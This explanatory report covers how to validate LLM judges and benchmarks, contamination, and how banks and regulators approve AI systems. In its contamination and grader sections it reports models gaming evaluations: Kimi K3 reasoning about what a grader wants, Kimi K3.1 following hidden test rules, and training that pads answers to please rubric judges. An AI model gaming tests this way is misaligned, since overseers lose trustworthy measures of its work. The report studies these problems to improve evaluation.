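The newer test repeatedly draws a sample of outputs and a few human grades for each. It then replaces one human grade per output with the judge's and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much agreement among the grades changes. Alpha subtracts chance agreement, much as kappa does. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by no more than 10%. For example, if the human graders' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. With the judge's grades included, disagreement can be at most 0.44, so alpha must be at least 0.56.

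Expert grades for about 100 outputs are often enough. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. The pass rate rose to 47% when each judge used its best prompt, though trying several prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck.

Both tests compare the judge only with the people who took part, so a pass doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are right. The newer test is also easier to pass when the analysts disagree more. Omar and colleagues recommend it only when alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there may be no shared standard for the judge to match.

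Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) chose the judge for *JHealthBench-L* by a rule they had set before comparing the candidates. The benchmark adapts 79 of OpenAI's HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians per case decided whether an existing response met each criterion, and a group made up mainly of physicians from the research team settled disagreements. This produced 997 reference verdicts.

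The rule for choosing a judge used balanced F1, a measure like macro-F1, with the physicians' agreement with each other, 0.756, as the reference. A judge counted as not inferior to the best candidate if the 95% confidence interval for its score minus the best candidate's stayed above −0.03. Among those judges, the researchers preferred one they could run themselves, then the cheapest commercial one. They would exclude any judge that gave too many unusable replies or whose repeated grades matched on less than 90% of criteria.

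| Judge | Balanced F1 | Average error in a conversation's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0.851 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without reasoning | 0.824 | −0.19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.795 | −0.22 |

Hisada and colleagues chose Qwen as the main judge and Gemini as a second judge to check its results. They had fixed the rule for choosing judges in advance, so they could not pick whichever measure favoured a judge they preferred.

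All nine candidate judges beat the reference line, but this doesn't show that they grade better than physicians. The line compares one physician with another, while the judges are scored against the settled verdicts. Against those verdicts, the first physician on each case scored 0.858 and the second 0.898, both higher than any judge. That comparison favours the physicians, because their grades helped determine the verdicts. A fair benchmark probably lies between the reference line and the physicians' scores.

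The bias in the last column of the table matters at least as much. On a scale where 1 is full marks, Gemini's grades were 0.14 too low on average and Qwen's were 0.05 too low, although their F1 scores were almost equal. A team that reports average scores should therefore include bias in its acceptance rule or correct for it.

The 79 conversations aren't a random sample of HealthBench, and the physicians graded responses from three models that weren't among the 18 later tested. The result is good evidence that Qwen can apply these criteria, but weaker evidence that its bias is equally small for all 18 models.

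### Choosing which answers the experts see

A random sample is the simplest choice, but the judge may be plainly right on most of the answers in it. Experts would find more mistakes by grading answers on which two judges disagree.

Suppose two judges disagree on 2,000 of 10,000 answers. The main judge is 25 points too lenient on those and 5 points too lenient on the other 8,000, so it is 9 points too lenient overall. The bank sends its analysts 150 of the disagreements and 50 of the other answers. A simple average over these 200 gives a bias of 20 points. Correcting for that would lower the model's estimated pass rate from 72% to 52%, when the correct figure is 63%.

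The bank can fix this by weighting each graded answer by one divided by its chance of selection. Each graded disagreement then represents about 13 answers, and every other graded answer represents 160. With these weights, the estimated bias is nine points again.

Weighting can't correct for answers that had no chance of being sampled. If the analysts saw only the answers on which the judges disagreed, and the bank assumed that the judges were right whenever they agreed, the bank would find a bias of only five points and report 67%. But judges do make the same mistakes, including on questions that none of them could answer.

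Selecting by stakes works the same way. A bank could have analysts grade every memo about a loan above $50 million and a random 2% of the rest. Each large-loan memo then has a weight of 1, and each other graded memo has a weight of 50. Memos found through customer complaints have no known chance of selection, so they can't be included in the estimate. They are still worth reading because they may reveal a fault the rubric should cover.

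A judge can help choose the sample without compromising the result. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a way to check whether an updated model is worse than its predecessor. When both versions give the same output, their scores don't differ, so experts need to grade only the cases where the outputs differ. A judge can direct experts to the most suspicious of these, provided that every case with differing outputs keeps some minimum chance of selection and that the choice comes before anyone sees the expert's grade. A biased judge would then waste expert time but not invalidate the conclusion.

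This could save a lot of work when a model returns a number or a decision. It would save much less on memos, because two versions of a model rarely write the same memo.

### Errors too rare to show up in an average

Suppose one memo in 500 cites an invented source that could lead the bank to approve a bad loan. About 20 memos in 10,000 would have this error. They would change the pass rate by at most 0.2 points, far less than the 2.9-point standard error, and a random sample of 200 memos would have a 67% chance of including none of them.

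If experts find no such error in $n$ random memos, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly $3/n$. For 200 memos that limit is 1.5%, which is weak reassurance. Experts would have to read about 1,500 memos without finding such an error to rule out a rate of one in 500, and about 3,000 to rule out one in 1,000. Boyeau and colleagues also warn that machine labels may not be trustworthy for certifying a model's worst-case safety.

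A judge can narrow the search, but experts still have to check some of the memos it doesn't flag. Suppose it flags 300 of the 10,000 memos and the analysts confirm 15 invented sources among them. They then read a random 500 of the other 9,700 and find none. The upper limit on the rate of invented sources in those 9,700 memos is 0.6%, so as many as 58 could remain.

Planting errors is a cheaper way to test the judge. If the bank inserted an invented source into each of 100 memos and the judge caught them all, the same rule would give an upper limit of about 3% on the judge's miss rate. That limit applies only to errors like the planted ones, and the model's own inventions may be harder to spot than those an analyst makes up for a test. The bank would also still need a random sample of the model's real work to learn how often it invents sources.

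## Does a high score mean good professional work?

Agreement between a judge model and experts shows that the grades are right for the tasks tested, but the score's validity as a measure of professional work depends on whether those tasks represent the job. Suppose a bank's judge model agrees with its analysts on all 500 answers to questions that define free cash flow as operating cash flow minus capital spending. The bank still doesn't know whether the model being tested would notice a $60 million tax refund, because no question required it to.

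Professional examinations raise the same problem. Language models can now pass all three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam in minutes, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFA, CPA Exams Prove Valuable Skills—Regardless of AI’s Progress*. When a person passes, an employer can infer many skills that the exam didn't test, because people who can learn that much finance can usually also question a client or notice a missing page in a file. A model may know the finance without having these other skills, so an employer can infer much less from its pass.

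### What 445 benchmarks measured

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology and applies to abilities that nobody can observe directly, such as financial reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes two signs of it. Scores should agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a finance benchmark ranked models exactly as a coding benchmark does, it would probably be measuring general ability rather than financial reasoning.

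Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmark makers deal with such questions in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each.

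| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses a model judge for at least some answers | 17.1% |
| Uses human ratings for at least some answers | 13.0% |
| Compares models using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
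| Presents evidence of its own validity | 53.4% |

Even where benchmark makers defined the ability they were testing, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Many makers also used whatever questions were readily available. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on those problems is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers. A bank would be misled in the same way if it tested a model on textbook accounts that lack the difficult notes found in real ones.

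The percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.524, where 1 is perfect. The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including several of the main ones in finance. Newer professional tests such as GDPval take their tasks from real work, so the figure of under 10% is probably too pessimistic for them. But realistic tasks alone don't show that scores predict anything outside the test, and fewer than a third of the benchmarks in the review were compared with a more realistic setting.

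### Test questions in the training data

A well-designed test can lose its validity if its questions and answers enter a model's training data, because the model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. Bean and colleagues think it is likely even when developers act in good faith, since training data includes much of the public web.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides unusually direct evidence that some models were trained on benchmark questions. It tested four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had further training as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers, though none of that material was in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base,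 from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, together with their reference solutions. In one case it copied a typing error from the original.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
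| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is too harsh as a measure of ability, because a model could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, drops from 100 to under 4, which is not a credible estimate of its real level. The adjustment is also too lenient on a model that has seen the questions but doesn't recite them. ERNIE's true rank is therefore unknown, but its original lead is not good evidence that it was the best of the four.

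A controlled experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a better idea of how much leaked questions can add. A copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 42.5% on average after training on 15,000 ordinary examples. A second copy scored 53.3% after training on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of six complete test sets. A third reached 61.2% by training on 1.2 million ordinary examples, so a developer could get more than half of the third copy's improvement over the first from a few thousand leaked examples.

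Agents may also learn the rules by which a test grades them. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical problems, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and hidden software checks that each voice stays within a range that the instructions don't mention. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. A well-read musician could guess such ranges, so this case alone proves little. But in ordinary attempts at 63 tasks, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules in nine, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also cites an audit in which a related model, Kimi K3.1, kept following a hidden rule after the auditors had edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as good guesswork.

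Even when a test has not leaked, developers can raise a model's score by training it on tasks that closely resemble the test. One sign of this is a lower score on slightly altered versions of familiar tasks. When 89 coding tasks were altered this way, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, and testing skilled programmers on both versions would show how much of the drop that explains.

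Evaluators in finance often keep their questions private, as Vals AI does with its 450 test questions. The makers of Financial Touchstone, which tests how well models understand annual reports, kept the reports, questions and answers off the public web until they formally released the benchmark. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used the benchmark to test twenty models, and compared models with different training cutoff dates to look for any remaining contamination.

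When test questions are kept private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Someone who tests a commercial model usually still has to send the questions to its developer's servers, and developers can still train on similar tasks. A bank that writes 100 new questions from this quarter's filings gets some protection against leaks and against training on similar tasks, but it will need new questions next year. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that as a test ages and its questions leak, most of the information it can still provide comes from the few questions that remain both hard and unexposed.

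### Answers written to please a grader

Developers increasingly use model judges in training as well as testing. The judge scores a model's answers against a rubric, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score well. If the judge has a weakness, the model learns to exploit it, and the model's score will rise on a benchmark that uses a similar judge.

Length is the best-documented reason a high score may not mean good professional work. Suppose a rubric gives points for mentioning currency risk, interest rate risk and the loss of a major customer. A credit memo that lists every risk the writer can think of will get all the points. A memo that explains the two risks that matter may get fewer, even though a credit committee would prefer it.

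OpenAI acknowledges that HealthBench, its test of health conversations, can reward longer answers in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts the scores. If $L$ is the length of an answer in characters and $p$ is the penalty for each additional 500, the rule is

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} - p \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains some. The penalty is 2.99 points on the original HealthBench, 3.92 on a harder subset and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. These are some of the results for the original test:

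| Model | Average length | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 characters | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 characters | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 characters | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 characters | 55.6 | 57.0 |

Of the eight OpenAI models in the comparison, GPT-5.1 has the highest score before adjustment for length and the lowest after it. Judged by unadjusted scores alone, OpenAI's models have become worse at health questions since GPT-5, but their adjusted scores have changed little. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher than the older models with or without the adjustment.

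The rule is crude, because a fixed penalty can't distinguish padding from a warning the patient needs. OpenAI also chose the penalty for a test on which its own models compete. Still, other researchers have begun to use it. *InclusionMed* (2026), a study of AI in healthcare, applies the penalty to HealthBench Professional before averaging 4,200 grades for each model.

Training against rubrics can raise one score while lowering another. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites an earlier project in which such training raised a model's score on the hard HealthBench subset from 9.46 to 33.17, but lowered its score on a difficult set of multiple-choice medical questions from 22.41 to 17.55. Test scores alone can't show whether the model became better at talking to patients while losing some medical knowledge, or mostly learned to write answers that rubric judges score highly.

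NAVER, a South Korean internet company, largely avoided that loss when it trained its own medical model, KMed-31B. The model's score on the hard subset rose from 23.80 to 51.48, and its results on four multiple-choice tests held steady or improved slightly. Some of the gain may well be real, because the model learned from its training examples to ask for missing information and question mistaken premises. But the score of 51.48, the highest in NAVER's comparison, is not adjusted for answer length. Under OpenAI's adjustment rule, a model whose answers averaged 4,000 characters would lose nearly 16 points on that subset.

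Models can have other habits that are harder to measure than length. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran Kimi K3 2,544 times on its own biology tests. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model repeatedly reasoned about what a "grader" would want, even when there was no grader. Its coding scores were close to those of the leading models, but on the biology tests it performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6. That gap could have causes unrelated to benchmarks, so the reasoning about graders is stronger evidence that the model was optimised for them. Adjusting scores for length would not correct for this.

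### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

The most useful evidence on validity comes from comparing scores with outcomes outside the test. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch, or change to the code, and software tests determine whether it passes. METR asked four people who maintain three of these projects whether they would accept such patches.

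The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much these decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would score 50%.

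Even after this allowance, the models scored 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than on the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Many of the rejections concerned style or project conventions, but some patches broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write a test to check one particular fix, so it may reject a different fix that works equally well. But when METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

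METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style faults. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2025, so the 24 points may not apply to current models. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year, which was not statistically significant, when METR counted only the four models that were the best available at their release.

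### Medical advice in the hands of the public

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomised study at Oxford of people using models to make medical decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

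Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action in each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which GPT-4o simulated the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
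| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. This may be partly because they left out important details, as participants did in their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

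Neither of the usual tests, medical exam questions and simulated patients, would have predicted this result. The researchers collected 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions about a condition correctly, but people who used it for that condition succeeded less than 20% of the time. How often simulated patients named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

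Part of the largest gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list would have had more chances to be right. The scoring can't explain the results on what to do, since everyone chose one of five options. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will bring better results with real users.

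The same thing could easily happen in a bank. A benchmark question includes the note about the tax refund among the files, but a hurried loan officer may paste in only the cash flow statement and ask whether the company can afford its debts.

### Twelve accountants who scored 37%

If a benchmark measures the ability to do a job, people who do that job for a living should pass it. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test of this by Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made training material and tests to AI developers. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of about five and a half years' experience, to work through four scenarios about closing a company's books at the end of a month. In each, they had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and produce a table of results.

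The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes. Other leading models also scored at or near 100%. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI would help the accountants, but the models' scores left no room for improvement.

The result is strong evidence that models can do this kind of task, and much faster than people. It is also evidence that the score does not measure professional competence, since all 12 participants were qualified accountants. Barton explains that the tasks came from a benchmark designed to make AI models fail, so they contained traps that build on one another, and one overlooked number could ruin a score. The task writers had expected junior accountants to score only about 30%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge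 of the company from earlier months, both of which help accountants avoid such mistakes at work.

The tasks left out talking to clients and deciding what to ask them, so a score of 100% doesn't show that a model can replace an accountant, as Barton acknowledges. The tasks were also simplified versions of those in the benchmark. Mercor (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 13% on the full version with a budget of $1 per run and 56% with $50. A manager who saw only the 100% would judge AI's ability in accounting very differently from one who saw only the 13%.

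Mercor has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and part of its business is building new tests. Barton concludes that benchmarks should move towards work that no single person could do, which would require many more expert hours of the kind that Mercor sells. But some of Barton's remarks are unfavourable to the product. Barton opens the article by observing that benchmark scores have risen sharply while AI seems to contribute "only slightly, if at all" to productivity growth in US statistics.

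That observation is weak evidence against benchmarks, because national productivity also depends on how many firms use AI, how well they reorganise their work around it and how statisticians count the results. Slow adoption could produce the same pattern even if the tests were valid. The observation does show that a large rise in scores need not bring a large economic gain soon afterwards.

### Experts who see only the finished document

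Expert grading solves some of these problems. A careful analyst would notice a padded memo, and a maintainer would notice code that nobody will be able to maintain. But most expert assessment covers only the finished work. The professionals who compared pieces of work for GDPval didn't see whether a client understood the slides. Even when experts judge that a spreadsheet is ready for a client or, as in FrontierFinance, that it would be quicker to rebuild than to correct, they are predicting what would happen in use. METR makes the same criticism of its own study, since its maintainers judged each patch once and never worked with the agent to improve it.

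A model can perform well on medical tasks without much improving the work of doctors who use it. Bean and colleagues cite research in which assessors rated clinical documents written by models as equal to or better than those written by doctors. They also cite an experiment in which doctors who used a model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors who didn't, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

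How much people gain from AI also depends on their experience. In a study of accountants who used AI at work, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior staff stepped in when the system's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output, even when the system marked it as uncertain, and they gained less. An expert panel would give that output a single grade, although its value differed between the two groups.

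Measuring outcomes directly is difficult in finance, because a loan may take years to fail and a good decision can still lose money. Banks can observe some things sooner, such as how long an analyst takes to turn a model's draft into an approved memo, how many figures change on the way, and how many mistakes a later audit finds. If a bank randomly chooses which memos start from a model's draft, comparing them with the other memos shows what the model contributes to the bank's actual work. The bank would still need experts for the audit, and the results might not apply to the next model.

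### Benchmarks as comparisons

Defenders of benchmarks reply that much of this criticism overlooks their purpose, which is to compare models under equal conditions. They argue that a 70% score can be useful for this without meaning that a model can do 70% of a job. METR partly agrees, saying that its results don't mean benchmarks are uninformative or that people should stop using them to compare models.

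The reply works when a benchmark distorts all the scores by a similar amount, like a grader who is equally harsh on every model. Slightly unrealistic tasks and tests that ignore coding style may both do that. Even then, the distortion isn't exactly equal, since METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and the automated tests would not detect that difference.

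Leaked questions and long answers distort some models' scores more than others, which is why ERNIE and GPT-5.1 could each go from first to last after an adjustment. The Oxford study also gives little reason to expect models tested alone to rank in the same order when people use them. Working alone, Command R+ named a relevant condition least often of the three models, at 90.8%. In conversations with people, it mentioned one most often, at 73.2%, compared with 67.0% for Llama 3 and 65.7% for GPT-4o. The differences between models in these conversations are within the margin of error, so the order may not have reversed, but Llama 3 no longer had the clear lead it had when working alone.

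A ranking can help a bank that has already decided to buy a model, particularly if it is based on private questions and several benchmarks produce similar rankings. It doesn't show whether any model is good enough to draft the bank's credit memos, because the top model may be inadequate and the tenth may be fine. To decide that, the bank needs to know how good the drafts would be and what its staff would do with them.

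## Who answers for approving a model in a financial firm?

A bank that lets a model draft credit memos is approving a system that includes the model, the documents it searches, the tools it can use and the staff who read its drafts. The bank approves that system for a particular purpose, and somebody there has to answer for the decision if the system fails. Leaderboards don't cover the rest of the system, its purpose or who is accountable for it. Two banks can therefore rightly reach opposite decisions about the same top-ranked model, since one may want first drafts for an officer to rewrite while the other wants to send loan decisions straight to customers.

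### Model risk management and effective challenge

Long before language models, banks developed a procedure called model risk management for deciding whether to approve statistical models, such as credit scores and forecasts of loan losses. Model risk is the potential for harm, such as a financial loss, when a bank acts on a model's output.

The best-known American text on the subject is SR 11-7, a letter issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning that informed people who are independent of a model's developers should test the model critically and be able to get it changed.

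The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with a text shared by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for effective challenge by people with the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

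A statistician who has never read a loan agreement does not have the expertise to challenge an AI credit assistant, and a credit officer who helped build it is not independent enough to do so. A model judge may have some of the expertise, but its independence is doubtful if it comes from the same developer as the model it grades. It also has no standing in the firm, so a person has to take a low score to the head of lending and insist on a delay.

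The agencies divide validation into three parts: validators examine whether the design makes sense, compare the model's outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring the model in use. Where a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, the Federal Reserve recommends using outcomes to test that judgement too. The guidance also covers models that a bank buys, even when the supplier won't reveal the code or the data behind them.

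### What current rules require

American banks have to work out for themselves how much of this applies to language models. The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance, calling it "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a simple statistical credit score, but not an assistant that summarises the credit file or a language model that grades the assistant's output, since both are generative.

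Banks must still control these tools despite the exclusion. The Federal Reserve expects each bank to use its own risk management to set controls for anything outside the guidance, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that the general expectations for banks apply to generative models. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must sort out many of the concerns about AI on their own.

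The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model risk management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. When the guidance came out, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to seek public comment on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

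The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) then introduced a framework for examiners in November. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order, and does not imply that a system outperforms people. The framework advises examiners that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more direct human oversight and more independent validation. The system's technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

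Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises two forms of oversight in the OCC's framework. A human in the loop reviews and approves each output before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can step in. The bank chooses between them according to the consequences, the volume of work and how easily it can reverse a mistake. The framework creates no new requirements, but it shows banks what examiners may ask about.

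US regulators have also begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that state examiners may use, Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

British regulators have mostly applied existing rules. The main text on models is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. One of its five principles is independent validation. According to the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), it formally applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes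 the statement as having "enforcement bite", and the PRA (2025) used it as the basis for discussing AI with 21 firms.

The UK is more definite about who is responsible. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named executives answer for particular parts of a firm. In November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. A bank therefore can't pass the blame to a supplier's model, or to the judge that approved it.

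How those managers should satisfy themselves is less clear. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which includes an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the document as helping firms apply existing rules. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complains that the FCA document explains little about what the regulator expects. His article came out six days before the FCA's page on agents.

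As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act treats systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Systems that assess only companies fall outside this category. Firms that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which is close to the American idea of effective challenge. A provisional agreement of May 2026, which Prometeia's validation specialists describe in a paper discussed below, would delay some of the high-risk obligations if it takes effect.

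These rules cover responsibility in much more detail than grading. Neither the American guidance nor SS1/23 sets a minimum benchmark score or a minimum rate of agreement between a model judge and experts. A bank has to choose those thresholds and be ready to defend them.

### Prometeia's five areas of validation

Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, argue that a financial firm should never approve a language-model system on benchmark results alone. They work at Prometeia, an Italian consultancy, and draw on their experience validating such systems for financial institutions. Their position paper reports no experiment, so it can't show that firms following its advice make fewer mistakes. Prometeia presumably also gains when banks pay for more validation.

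They divide the work into five areas:

- **Data:** whether the documents that the system searches are relevant, clean and safe to use.
- **Model design:** whether the model, the search method and the instructions suit the task.
- **Performance:** whether answers are correct, complete, consistent and supported by the documents.
- **Use and governance:** who is responsible, when the system must refer a case to a person, and which changes require fresh validation.
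- **IT architecture and implementation:** whether the system copes with heavy use, security threats and a supplier's outage.

Most benchmarks cover only part of the third area. Validators can measure much of the data, performance and IT work, but they have to assess design and governance mainly by judgement. The evidence should support approval, conditional approval or rejection.

Payzun and colleagues want banks to use model judges as evidence, not as "a source of truth". They recommend fixing the judge's version, documenting its prompt, using several different judges where possible, and calibrating the scores against human-rated examples. When the judges' scores differ widely, an expert should review the case. For example, if three judges rate a summary's accuracy 5, 5 and 2 out of 5, the average of 4 looks good but could hide an invented figure that only the third judge detected.

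This uses experts' time sensibly, but it won't catch errors that the judges share, because no expert is alerted when the judges all make the same mistake. Payzun and colleagues call this problem the "agreement illusion" and also recommend periodic expert checks for high-risk uses. Those checks would have to include a random sample of cases on which the judges agreed. The paper doesn't specify how much disagreement should trigger a review, so each bank would have to decide.

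### An assistant that summarises credit files

Suppose a bank wants an assistant to summarise the files of companies applying for loans. A separate search program finds relevant pages in each file, and a language model condenses them into two pages for a credit officer. One applicant is the company with the $60 million tax refund. If it gets the loan, it will owe $230 million a year in interest and repayments. Its free cash flow of $270 million covers that 1.17 times. Without the refund, its free cash flow would be $210 million, which covers the payments 0.91 times, so in a similar year it could make them only if it received another refund.

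The bank could divide the checking as follows:

| Question | Who or what checks it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the $270 million match the accounts? | Software | Whether it is the right figure for this loan |
| Did the assistant open only this company's file, and do the cited pages exist? | Software, using the system's logs | Whether those pages support the summary |
| Does each cited page support the sentence that cites it? | Model judge | Facts that the summary leaves out |
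| Does the summary mention every item on the officers' checklist, such as one-off income and late payments? | Model judge | Anything that nobody put on the list |
| Does the refund change the case for lending? | Credit officer | Whatever the officer has no time to look for |
| Does the summary as a whole give a fair picture of the company? | Credit officer, with the full file | The same |

Software can settle the first two questions because each has a definite answer in the records. The judge can only screen for likely faults, which someone then has to confirm. Model judges are poor at noticing omissions unaided, so the check in the fourth row depends largely on the officers' checklist.

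The officer's questions depend on the purpose of the loan. Last year's refund may hardly matter if the company wants to borrow for three months until a customer pays, but it could be decisive for a seven-year loan. An officer may also know things about the borrower that nobody has written down.

The bank also needs to test the system as a whole. It takes 40 old files in which officers had recorded an important one-off item, removes the officers' notes so that the assistant can't copy them, and asks it to summarise each file. The assistant misses the item in 12 of the 40 summaries.

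Payzun and colleagues recommend rerunning such failures with one component held fixed. Here, the bank gives the model the page that contains the item. The new summary mentions the item in 9 of the 12 cases, so the search program had probably failed to find the page. In the other three, the model had the page and still left the item out. Replacing the model with a higher-ranked one could fix at most three of the 12 failures, so the bank needs to repair the search program first.

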